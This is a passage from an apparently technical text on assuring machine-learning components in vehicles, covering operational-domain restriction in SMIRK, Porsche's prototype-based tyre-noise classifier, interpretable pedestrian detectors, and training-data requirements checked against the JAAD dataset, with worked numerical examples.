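Restricting the ODD adds a condition, such as "it is daytime", to the assumptions A in Burton's safety contract. The guarantees G no longer have to hold for the excluded inputs, but the component's output for those inputs doesn't change. The measured failure rate falls if the component fails more often on the excluded inputs than on the rest.

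Limiting SMIRK to pedestrians within 80 m excludes most of the detector's misses. Over all distances, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 4,255 of 202,712 images, or 2.1%. Within 80 m, the same network missed 210 of about 152,000, or 0.14%. Nearly all the misses beyond 80 m were of the child, who fills only a few pixels at that distance. The limit makes sense for this car, which covers about 78 m in four seconds at 70 km/h, so a pedestrian standing further away does not yet trigger the system.

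An invented example shows how much a restriction can gain. Suppose that 90% of a brake's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, when it fails in 0.1% of them, and 10% happen at night, when it fails in 2%. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

Night accounts for a tenth of the encounters but more than two thirds of the failures. If the developers exclude it, the rate drops to 0.001. In practice, some night encounters will slip past the exclusion, for instance because the system mistakes dusk for day. If 5% of them do, they make up 0.5% of the original total, and the failure rate while the brake is active becomes

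(0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 + 0.005) ≈ 0.0011

An exclusion that works 95% of the time keeps almost all of the gain. This calculation treats the encounters that the exclusion misses as ordinary night encounters, but they may be harder. If the brake fails in 20% of them, the rate rises to about 0.0021, twice the daytime rate.

Developers also have to set the boundary before running the test that confirms it. If they exclude the conditions where failures occurred and reuse the same test results, they will underestimate the failure rate in the remaining conditions, because some of the failures occurred in the excluded conditions by chance. They need new test data from the narrower domain.

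### What an exclusion takes away

A restriction removes some of the system's function. Of 10,000 encounters in the invented example, 1,000 happen at night. If the brake stays enabled at night, it fails in 20 of those 1,000. If the developers disable it at night, it helps in none of them, and the failure rate improves only because those encounters are no longer counted.

Whether the restriction makes people safer depends on whether the vehicle still drives at night. A driverless vehicle that stays parked at night won't encounter pedestrians then, but a driver who continues without the emergency brake still will, and has to avoid them without its help. Switching the brake off may still be right if it would often brake in the dark for pedestrians who aren't there, or if drivers would rely on it too much.

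Some conditions also can't be usefully excluded. Taking construction workers out of SMIRK's ODD would improve its results, but nobody can keep them off the road. To know that it was outside its ODD, the car would have to recognise a worker, which is the task it does unreliably. Developers have to address this kind of weakness by changing the training data or the filter.

Makers can also begin with a narrow domain and widen it later. For example, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over the driving in motorway traffic, for speeds of up to 60 km/h in 2021 and up to 95 km/h in 2024. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs about 2.5 times the distance to brake from 95 km/h, and the system has to recognise obstacles from further away. We cannot tell from the two speed limits which functions depend on ML components,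 how often those components make errors, or whether the maker changed a trained model to justify the higher speed.

Widening a domain can invalidate design choices that relied on the old limits. SMIRK can make each rejection permanent only because its ODD never contains more than one object at a time. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes added images of scenes in which several pedestrians cross. To handle such scenes, SMIRK would have to track which object it had rejected, or it might ignore every pedestrian after a single rejection.

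AI Sweden says the original safety case proves that the ML component has achieved its safety goals. Even without the doubt about successive images, it would prove this only for the simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, rules out any use of SMIRK in real vehicles.

### Recognising the edge of the domain

An exclusion protects people only if the driver or the system notices when the car leaves the permitted conditions. The car can easily check some limits, such as the maximum speed of 70 km/h, or nightfall, which a light sensor can detect. Other limits are much harder to check. Confirming that only one pedestrian is present depends on the same kind of detector that the limit is meant to help. Sensors also cannot establish in advance that a pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line.

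Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or cube changed too little of the image for the autoencoder to detect. They switched to the contents of the detected box, stretched to a fixed shape, which worked better for rejecting objects. As a result, SMIRK has a filter for strange objects but no longer checks the surroundings. Borg and colleagues expect later designs to combine checks on different parts of the image.

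The filter could not replace that check because it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. If the detector misses someone in the dark, the filter has no box to examine. SMIRK also has no user interface to warn the driver that conditions are outside the ODD. Its fallback is the driver, who remains in control whenever SMIRK does not brake. A driverless vehicle would need a different fallback, such as slowing down and stopping.

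During development, the filter could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians close to the car, so Borg and colleagues turned it off for objects less than 10 m away. They attribute the problem to having too few close-up training images. A monitor that depends on training data can therefore have insufficiencies like those of the detector it checks. This supports the National Academies' warning about ML components that detect the limits of the domain.

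### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

A written ODD covers only the conditions its writers thought of. This causes little trouble in a simulator, where only scripted objects appear. SMIRK uses five plain shapes to represent all the animals, signs and litter of a real road, and Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded operating conditions. Experts usually write the ODD early in development. They can often give a sensible range for each quantity, but they find it harder to state how the quantities depend on one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. An ODD made only of separate ranges admits combinations that never occur in service or that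 nobody has tested.

In the proposed method, each recorded condition becomes a point with one coordinate for each quantity, such as speed or altitude. Around each point i the method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, it combines the values from all N points into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

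The condition lies inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold ζ. Suppose two nearby points contribute 0.5 and 0.4, and the others almost nothing. The score is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the new condition is inside the ODD, although neither point alone would have been enough.

To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the recorded conditions and decide what share of genuine operating conditions they are prepared to exclude by mistake. They can also supply conditions they know are outside the domain. Each must score no more than ξ, a limit lower than ζ. If one scores too high, the method narrows the bell that contributes most to its score and checks again, until none scores above ξ. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

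The share of mistaken exclusions limits lost function but not danger. In the day-and-night example, it would cap the number of daytime encounters in which the brake switches itself off unnecessarily. The number of night encounters in which the brake wrongly stays active depends on how closely the recorded points and the known outside conditions follow the true boundary.

The method can also help recognise the edge of the domain, since a monitor can calculate the score while the system runs. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks because a learned detector would itself need training, a safety argument and even an ODD. Their method gives the same boundary for the same data, whatever the order of the records. They report that earlier work in aviation also characterised ODDs from data, but without this property or a formal way to compare two ODDs. They test their method on synthetic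 benchmarks and one aviation case.

Recorded data can reveal combinations that an expert would have overlooked, but only among the recorded quantities. If the records contain speed and light but not the state of the lens, mud on the lens does not change the score. The boundary also does not reflect how often each condition occurred, because the method merges near-identical records. Developers still need those frequencies to calculate an overall failure rate. They also need to test the component separately throughout the domain, because the model can perform badly even in conditions that appear often in the records.

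## Porsche's tyre-noise classifier: choosing the learning technique

Besides restricting the operating domain, which leaves the trained model unchanged, developers can train a different kind of model whose behaviour they can analyse directly instead of inferring it only from tests. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes such a choice in a joint project of the Fraunhofer institute and Porsche. Microphones in a car's wheel housings record tyre noise, and a classifier uses it to determine in real time whether the road is dry. The chassis and powertrain controls then adapt to the available grip, for instance by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler. A road counts as dry only if there is no material between it and the tyre, so water and snow both make it "not dry".

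Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* describes a production use of the same physical effect. In the 911's Wet Mode, acoustic sensors in the front wheel housing detect the spray that the tyres throw up. Burton and colleagues do not say whether their classifier is part of Wet Mode.

### How looser limits led to a stricter requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If the risk is low enough, the hazard is rated QM (quality management) instead, and ordinary good development practice is sufficient.

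An earlier version of the tyre-noise classifier needed only QM. The vehicle function that used its output limited the car's response, so a wrong result could do little harm. To get more benefit from the classifier, Porsche considered loosening these limits. For example, if the car could change its spoiler only slightly when the classifier output "dry", it would stay stable even on a wet road. With a wider range of settings, the same mistake could leave the car set up for grip that its tyres do not have.

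The rest of the vehicle would now offer less protection against the model's errors, although the model had not become worse. The classifier therefore received its own ASIL B requirement not to output "dry" when the road is not dry.

The opposite error, outputting "not dry" on a dry road, violates no safety goal because the car only uses more cautious settings than it needs. Burton and colleagues treat "dry" as the positive class, so the dangerous error is a false positive, whereas for a pedestrian detector it is usually a false negative. SMIRK had no similarly harmless error, because both a missed pedestrian and ghost braking can kill.

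The developers needed a technique that keeps false "dry" results rare but still recognises enough dry roads to be worth installing. The safety requirement alone was not enough to choose one, because a classifier that always output "not dry" would meet it but be useless.

### Learning the prototypes

They chose Adaptive Generalised Learning Vector Quantisation (AGLVQ), one of a family of techniques that represent each class by one or more prototypes. Prototypes are typical examples that the model compares with every new input. Burton and colleagues describe the adaptive version only in words. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematics of the basic version, GLVQ.

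Software first turns each recording into a list of numbers called features. Suppose there are only two, the loudness in a low and in a high frequency band. Each recording is then a point x on a plane, and each prototype w is a point on the same plane. The squared distance between them is

d(x, w) = (x₁ − w₁)² + (x₂ − w₂)²

For each labelled recording, the training algorithm finds the nearest prototype of the correct class, at squared distance d⁺, and the nearest prototype of a wrong class, at squared distance d⁻. It then calculates

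μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) ÷ (d⁺ + d⁻)

This value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the correct prototype is nearer. In the simplest version, training lowers the sum of these values over all recordings by moving the prototypes in small steps. Each step moves the correct prototype towards a recording and the wrong one away from it.

Suppose the "dry" prototype is at (2, 1), the "not dry" prototype is at (5, 5), and a recording of a dry road is at (3, 2). Then d⁺ = 1 + 1 = 2 and d⁻ = 4 + 9 = 13, so μ = −11 ÷ 15, or about −0.73. One training step with a step size of 1 moves the "dry" prototype to about (2.23, 1.23) and the "not dry" prototype to about (5.07, 5.11). This lowers μ to about −0.84.

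### Classifying a new sound

Basic GLVQ gives a new input the class of its nearest prototype. The version in the Porsche project is more cautious. It sets a threshold θ around the "dry" prototype and outputs "dry" only for sounds within that distance. It also shifts the prototype to suit the current situation, using a polynomial that the developers fit to additional information about the context, c. In symbols, the rule is

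"dry" if ‖x − w(c)‖ ≤ θ, otherwise "not dry"

where w(c) is the shifted prototype and the bars stand for the ordinary distance, without squaring.

Suppose training ends with the "dry" prototype at (3, 2) and the "not dry" prototype at (6, 6), the context requires no shift, and θ is 2. A new sound at (4, 3) is 1.41 from the "dry" prototype, so the output is "dry". A sound at (4.5, 3.5) is 2.12 from it, so the output is "not dry", even though the "not dry" prototype is farther away, at 2.92. A sound at (10, 0) resembles neither prototype and also produces "not dry", which is the safe answer.

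A prototype consists of the same features as a recording, so engineers can plot the two side by side. Experts on the project could therefore check whether the prototypes matched the known properties of sounds from dry and non-dry roads. They could also examine how the polynomial moved the "dry" prototype and look for situations where errors were likely. The parameters of a deep network have no such direct counterpart in the recordings.

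Prototypes are not always easy to interpret. In Saralajew and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, training could move a prototype outside the range of possible pixel values, so it no longer corresponded to any real image. Keeping the prototypes within that range reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

### What a single prototype can represent

Before relying on a technique, developers have to justify that it can represent the function they want. With one "dry" prototype and one threshold, the technique classifies a sound as dry if it falls within a circle in the two-feature example, or a sphere if there are more features. This works only if sounds from dry roads fall inside such a region and sounds from non-dry roads fall outside it.

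Suppose there were only one feature, with a value of 1 for dry asphalt, 5 for wet asphalt and 9 for dry concrete. Any single "dry" region that includes both dry surfaces would also include wet asphalt, and more training data would not change this. The developers would need a second "dry" prototype, a better feature or a correction for the type of road.

Burton and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Because they had only one prototype for "dry", they had to trade safety against performance, and the classifier generalised poorly to completely new road surfaces. The polynomial helped somewhat, but in some situations it moved the "dry" prototype slightly towards the sounds of non-dry roads. In the numerical example, a wet road at (5, 4.5) is 3.20 from the prototype at (3, 2), well outside the threshold. If the polynomial moves the prototype to (4, 3), the distance falls to 1.80 and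 the classifier wrongly outputs "dry".

The features also matter, because no classifier can separate dry from non-dry sounds if pre-processing maps them to nearly the same point. The project's validation plan therefore included a check that pre-processing preserved the differences between them.

Other developers have used different techniques for similar tasks. In *Speed dependent wet road surface detection using acoustic measure*, researchers drove a car with a microphone around Coventry and got their best results with support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. Rajagopal, Winzell and colleagues (2025), at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology, use deep networks to classify road type from the sound recorded by microphones on the car. The tyre-noise task therefore does not require prototypes. Burton and colleagues do not report how any other technique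 performed on their recordings.

### Robustness to small changes

The technique also limits the effect of small changes in the features. If a disturbance moves the features by some amount, the distance to a fixed prototype changes by at most that amount. The sound at (4, 3) is 0.59 inside the threshold, so it remains "dry" under any smaller disturbance. A wet road matters more for safety. If its sound is at (5, 5), it is 3.61 from the "dry" prototype, and only a disturbance of at least 1.61 could produce a false "dry".

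This guarantee covers changes in the features, but the model may be more sensitive to changes in the sound itself. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) consider models in which a deep network calculates the features. They prove that if the classifier tolerates a change of ε in the features, and the network enlarges small changes by a factor of at most L, the whole model tolerates a change of ε ÷ L in its input. With L = 10, a margin of 0.59 in the features guarantees only 0.059 in the input. If L is unknown, the guarantee does not extend to the input.

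The guarantee also requires the prototype to stay in place. In the false "dry" example, the sound did not change. It had been outside the threshold by 1.20, but the polynomial moved the prototype farther than that, by 1.41.

Saralajew and colleagues tested robustness by searching for changes to images of digits that would make a model misclassify them. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly under the most damaging attack they tried. In one test they limited the total size of the change to 1.5, and in the other they let every pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

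| Model | Original images | Limited total change | Limited change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Neural network trained on disturbed images | 99% | 52% | 93% |
| GLVQ, 1 prototype per class | 83% | 49% | 2% |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per class | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| GLVQ with a learned distance, 1 prototype per class | 88% | 3% | 0% |

With one prototype per class, GLVQ was less accurate than the ordinary network on the original images and hardly more robust. It gained a clear advantage only with many prototypes, and only against changes of limited total size. When GLVQ also learned how to weight and combine the features in its distance measure, it lost nearly all its robustness. The network trained on disturbed images was by far the best against the kind of change used in its training.

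These percentages do not carry over to the Porsche classifier, because digits differ from tyre noise and road noise is not designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. But they are evidence against assuming that every prototype method is robust. Analysing the particular model can provide stronger evidence. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) show how to calculate exactly the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, when Euclidean distance is used both to make the decision and to measure the change. They also trained a prototype classifier for digits that had better guarantees of this kind than neural networks. Burton and colleagues did not investigate deliberate attacks on their classifier.

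### From the technique to the assurance argument

The choice of technique was one part of a larger argument. The developers first built a domain model, a structured list of everything that might affect the sound. It covered the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels. They divided each into properties, such as a tyre's rubber mixture, pressure and size. Even for this fairly simple function, there were too many combinations to test. Ten properties with four values each, for example, would give more than a million.

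The developers used expert knowledge to reduce that number. They tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes, since they found no sign that size interacted with other properties to affect the classifier. Burton and colleagues say the technique's smooth behaviour also let the developers omit some properties from the field tests. For instance, they could study the influence of tread depth without expecting a sudden jump between two similar tyres.

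However, smoothness alone does not justify testing only the smallest and largest tyres. A medium-sized tyre on a wet road might still sound more like a dry road than either of them does. To rule this out, the developers would need to know how far the features can move between the tested sizes, and check that the wet-road sounds of both tested tyres are outside the threshold by more than that distance. A distance-based technique has an advantage here because it lets engineers measure this margin.

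The decision rule further reduces the risk of a false "dry". The component combines samples from several sensors over several time steps before it outputs "dry", and it outputs "not dry" if predictions conflict. Suppose it required four "dry" readings, and each reading was wrong on 10% of wet roads and right on 95% of dry ones. If the errors were independent, the component would output a false "dry" on 0.01% of wet roads and still recognise about 81% of dry roads. As with the aircraft's successive images, the benefit is smaller if errors cluster, for instance on an unusual surface.

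The developers therefore also tested the component with simulated noise, with structured cases from the domain model, and on test tracks and public roads. When a field test produced an anomaly that the domain model could not explain, they refined the model. They also added difficult cases from the road to the tests they repeat after each change. These steps address triggering conditions that nobody thought of at the start and that inspecting a prototype cannot reveal.

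The assurance case lists the strengths of AGLVQ, its known weaknesses and the measures against them. One weakness is that the ordinary distance ignores how features relate to each other. In the numerical example, sounds at (4, 3) and (4, 1) are equally far from the prototype at (3, 2). If the two loudness values always rise and fall together on dry roads, the second sound is much more suspicious, but the classifier treats both as "dry". Burton and colleagues propose adding run-time checks for uncertain results and unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that, because of the technique's limitations, much of the proof must come from the training data and validation results.

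They publish few of those results. They name their metrics, including accuracy, precision and recall, and say that they set acceptance criteria for the accuracy of each class. But they do not give the measured accuracy, the rate of false "dry" results, any threshold or the distance driven in the field tests. They conclude that an assurance case for such a component is feasible and recommend that a qualified third party examine it, but leave open what statistical performance the classifier has to demonstrate. Their account is good evidence that the technique made the classifier easier to analyse, but it does not show whether the classifier makes fewer dangerous errors than a deep network would.

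### Interpretable models and deep networks

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general case in 2019 for models that are interpretable by design. Training an opaque model and then explaining its outputs with a second method, such as a heat map, gives only a limited picture of how the model works. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, and holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the task. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, applies her argument to pedestrian detection, a much harder task than recognising tyre noise.

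The tyre-noise classifier could be simple because engineers knew which features of the sound to use. Feifel argues that hand-designed features for street images do not achieve the performance and generalisation that automated driving requires. Khan and colleagues make a related point about prototype methods, noting that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of their similarity. If a pedestrian moves a few pixels to the left, many pixel values change although the scene is almost the same. Developers therefore use a deep network to calculate the features, then compare these with prototypes.

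Feifel built a pedestrian detector of this kind with four prototypes. The table compares it with ordinary detectors on street images from the Cityscapes dataset. Each figure is the share of clearly visible pedestrians the detector missed, averaged over several permitted rates of ghost detections (detections with no real pedestrian nearby). MDLA and HRNet are the networks that calculate the features.

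| Detector | Network for features | Missed in the foreground | Missed in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MDLA | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| With prototypes | MDLA | 0.16% | 3.66% |
| Ordinary | HRNet | 0.08% | 2.71% |

With the same feature network, the prototype detector missed fewer pedestrians than the ordinary detector in the foreground but more in the background. The ordinary detector with HRNet missed fewer than both of them in each area. The prototype detector's improvement of one percentage point in the foreground is also uncertain, because a larger change occurred without prototypes. When Feifel retrained the ordinary MDLA detector and used this same measure to select the best version from training, its miss rate fell from 2.61% to 1.16%.

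These results support Rudin's view that an interpretable design need not reduce accuracy, but the prototypes in this detector explain very little. Feifel looked at the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and found it hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another. An expert can recognise the sound of a dry road in a list of loudness values, but has no comparable way to interpret a point in a feature space learned by a network. Feifel also considers it infeasible and unnecessary to make every layer of a deep network interpretable.

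A second design replaces the unlabelled prototypes with body parts (head, torso, arm and leg). The network has to place image features from each part close together and away from the background, so a person can check whether it has found a leg where there is one. On synthetic street images, this detector missed 2.44% of foreground pedestrians with MDLA, against 2.71% for a comparable ordinary detector. With HRNet, it missed 3.38%, against 3.24% for the ordinary detector.

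Feifel also compared how well the detectors found pedestrians in real images after training only on synthetic ones. The interpretable detector, which uses body parts, missed 10.0% of foreground pedestrians, and the ordinary one missed 11.7%. After further training on unlabelled real images, the interpretable detector's rate fell to 3.1%. An ordinary detector trained on labelled real images missed only 0.24%, so suitable training data mattered far more than an interpretable design in this comparison.

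Adding prototypes to a deep network does not restore the guarantee of robustness either, because the network may greatly enlarge a small change in the image. Khan and colleagues trained their networks to limit this enlargement. On images of digits, their combined model kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, while all the models without the limit essentially collapsed. But they enforced the limit only at sampled points around the training data, so they call the robustness empirical rather than guaranteed.

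In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues take a different approach to selecting algorithms, for a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They follow the development cycle of ISO/PAS 8800, which includes selecting and designing the algorithm. They advise matching the model to the function, such as using a vision model for images, and combining algorithms with different weaknesses. Interpretability is not among their listed criteria. They accept that complex models are essentially black boxes, and add a conventional motion detector that can detect people the network misses.

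Kurzidem and colleagues' own network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people (about 25%) in a deliberately difficult test set. They calculate that combining nine successive images would reduce this to less than 10⁻⁵, the limit they take from industrial standards, if the errors are independent. But that limit applies to dangerous failures per hour, whereas their result is a probability for each group of nine images. If a person were near the robot and the system made one such decision every second, even independent errors would lead to about 0.015 misses per hour, well over a thousand times the limit.

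As in the aircraft example, successive errors are unlikely to be independent. The network tended to miss people bending down to tie a shoe or half hidden by a box. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore rely on several cameras to detect hidden people and on the motion detector to detect people in unusual poses. The motion detector is not biased towards upright figures as the network is, but it may miss someone who crouches and keeps still.

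## Pedestrians at a crossing: refining the criteria for training data

In Feifel's comparison, suitable training data reduced missed pedestrians far more than an interpretable design did. To collect suitable data, developers need criteria for what the data must contain. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived such criteria for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the UK. They then checked the criteria against JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a public set of dashboard-camera clips on which they had trained a detector.

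### From the car to the camera image

The derivation starts with a requirement for the whole car, which must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would also apply to a car without an ML component. The ODD covers UK roads in daylight and in varying weather. To simplify the example, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people cross the road only at the crossing.

The next requirements concern the car's object-detection component. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, this component must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it (RQ1). Gauerhof and colleagues assume a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and conclude that the car needs about 50 metres to stop. By their own figures, however, it needs only 25 metres, because it stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30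 km/h. The 50-metre limit is still sensible, since it leaves 1.5 seconds to confirm the detection before braking begins.

Two further limits define how well the component must detect pedestrians. It may miss a pedestrian in at most one of five frames (RQ1.1), because the next component ignores a change that lasts a single frame. At 30 frames per second, five frames take a sixth of a second, in which the car travels 2.8 metres. The component must also locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm (RQ1.2). RQ2 extends these limits to every situation in the ODD, and RQ3 to specified faults, such as a worn sensor.

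### Four properties of the data

These limits do not specify which images to collect, so Gauerhof and colleagues derive 14 data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17. They sort these requirements by four properties that AMLAS also uses.

- *Relevant* data match the domain in which the model will operate. RQ5, for example, requires the crossings in the images to be of types found on UK roads.
- *Complete* data cover the ways in which that domain varies. RQ11 requires images of pedestrians at a sufficient range of distances, up to the distance at which the car has to decide whether to stop.
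- *Accurate* data have correct labels. RQ14 requires every bounding box to enclose the whole pedestrian.
- *Balanced* data contain comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature, as RQ17 requires.

Most of the data requirements follow from a limit in a higher-level requirement. RQ11 follows from the 50 metres in RQ1, and RQ14 from the 50 cm in RQ1.2. If a label cuts off an arm that reaches 30 cm towards the road, a detector's position estimate could be 50 cm from the label but 80 cm from the person, and the test would still count it as correct.

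Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, where seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment already produce 16,856 combinations. Instead of covering every combination, developers can check that every pair of conditions occurs somewhere in the data. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, did this for images of railway tracks and found 712 of 714 pairs. But the images included no fog, and the check could not reveal this because fog was not on the list of conditions. Sahu and Carlan also note that one image is enough to cover a combination, so full coverage does not make the data balanced.

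### Checking JAAD against the requirements

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) presents a dataset of 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, compiled to study how pedestrians and drivers behave towards each other. About four in five clips come from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk, and none from the UK. The table summarises how JAAD fared against each requirement.

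| Requirement | What the data must have | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4 | Roads seen from a vehicle | Assessed only together with RQ5 |
| RQ5 | Crossing types found in the UK | Not met: no UK locations |
| RQ6 | Pedestrians of the kinds that use UK crossings | Not met: no people with disabilities, too little variety in skin colour |
| RQ7 | Image format like that of the car's sensors | Met |
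| RQ8 | Camera position like that in the car | Met |
| RQ9 | Sufficient range of surroundings | Partly met: rain and snow, but no fog |
| RQ10 | Sufficient range of pedestrians | Partly met: various ages and heights, but nobody running |
| RQ11 | Sufficient range of distances | Not met: most pedestrians are very close |
| RQ12 | Sufficient range of concealment | Partly met: some half-hidden pedestrians |
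| RQ13 | Effects of known system faults | Not met: no such images |
| RQ14 | Boxes that enclose the whole pedestrian | Not shown |
| RQ15 | Boxes at most 10% larger than necessary | Not shown |
| RQ16 | Correct labels for all pedestrians | Not shown |
| RQ17 | Comparable numbers for each class and feature | Not shown |

JAAD clearly meets only the two camera requirements. It also meets RQ4 in substance, since the clips show roads from a car. Gauerhof and colleagues judge RQ4 and RQ5 together as failed, but the reasons they give concern only the types of crossing. They conclude that a public dataset like JAAD cannot satisfy the safety requirements of their scenario, though it can help a team explore and refine them.

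Gauerhof and colleagues found no umbrellas, waterproof jackets or sunsets in the dataset, but Kotseruba and colleagues describe people with umbrellas and hooded jackets in heavy rain or snow, and a few clips in which a low sun shines straight into the camera. Gauerhof and colleagues also give the number of images as about 82,000 per clip, but *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) gives 82,000 as the total for the dataset, and a 15-second clip at 30 frames per second has only 450.

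For accuracy, Gauerhof and colleagues knew which software the labellers had used but found no account of how anyone had checked the boxes. JAAD's first labels had a more basic problem, because Kotseruba and colleagues drew boxes only around people who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention. A detector trained on an image with an unlabelled bystander learns to treat that person as background. According to *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018), the later labels include bystanders but use a single box for groups whose members were hard to tell apart. Such a box does not fit requirements written for one pedestrian per box.

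A team can measure label quality by having experts inspect a random sample. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts examined 200 images from a relabelled pedestrian dataset and found that 2 of 379 pedestrians (about 0.5%) had no box. With so few cases, the true rate could be nearly 2%. The team can also use the sample to estimate how often each kind of pedestrian occurs, which Gauerhof and colleagues could not establish for JAAD. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports a notable class imbalance in JAAD.

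### What the detector missed

Gauerhof and colleagues measured the averaged miss rate of their detector, a convolutional neural network, using the same metric as Feifel. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels high. The table breaks this result down by the pedestrian's height in the image and by how much of the person is hidden behind something else.

| Height in pixels | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden | Fully visible, in snow |
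|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% | no result |

Gauerhof and colleagues could not test RQ1.1 directly because they had no system for tracking a pedestrian from frame to frame. The overall result still makes it very doubtful that the detector could meet RQ1.1, because a detector that never missed more than one frame in five would have a miss rate of at most 20%. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer people but produce more ghost detections.

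The smallest pedestrians had by far the highest miss rates, which fits the gap that the data check found under RQ11. A person's height in the image halves when the distance doubles. If a camera has the same 1,280-pixel width as the one in the car and a 50-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 47 pixels high at 50 metres. With such a camera, the test would leave out the pedestrians that RQ1 concerns, because it only counts people at least 50 pixels high.

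In snow, the detector missed fewer fully visible pedestrians in three of the four size groups with results. Gauerhof and colleagues report that the snow was only lying on the ground, so this does not show that the detector can cope with a snowstorm. They do not say how many pedestrians these figures are based on.

### Over-fitting and under-fitting in the same domain

A high miss rate in one group can have two opposite causes, over-fitting and under-fitting. An over-fitted model performs well on its training data but poorly on new data, because it has learned accidental details of the training images. An under-fitted model performs poorly on both, because it has not learned the pattern. A single network can over-fit in some conditions and under-fit in others within one ODD, because its training data may contain far more examples of some conditions than of others.

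The following figures are invented.

| Condition | Training images | Missed in training data | Missed in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby adults, clear weather | 50,000 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Nearby adults, falling snow | 40 | 0% | 15% |
| Distant adults, clear weather | 20,000 | 18% | 19% |

The network has memorised the 40 training images of falling snow. It finds every person in them but misses 15% of the people in new snow scenes. The remedy is more varied snow data. The network misses distant adults nearly as often in the training images as in new ones, so 20,000 more similar images would probably change little. The developers could instead use a camera with higher resolution, give these cases more weight in training, or choose a larger network.

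The overall miss rates would hide both problems if most test images showed nearby adults in clear weather. Developers therefore need to compare training and test results separately for each condition. Gauerhof and colleagues do not report miss rates on the training data, so we cannot tell which of the two problems their detector had with small pedestrians.

### Balanced training data and representative test data

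RQ17 helps with training, which usually minimises the average loss and so can neglect rare conditions. If a condition makes up half of the training images instead of 1%, poor performance in that condition affects the average far more. A dataset can also have balanced classes but still be unbalanced in other features. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, which was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

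Test data for estimating a failure rate must instead reflect how often each condition occurs in operation. Suppose a condition occurs in 1% of encounters and the component fails in 10% of those, while it fails in 0.1% of the rest. The failure rate in operation is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

If the test set contains equal numbers of both kinds of encounter, the measured rate is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

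The second figure is 25 times the first, although the component is the same. Overrepresenting an easy condition would be just as misleading in the other direction. RQ17 does not distinguish between training and test data, and under AMLAS, teams should show that all their datasets meet the data requirements. A team that applied RQ17 to its test set and reported only the overall result would get the 5% figure.

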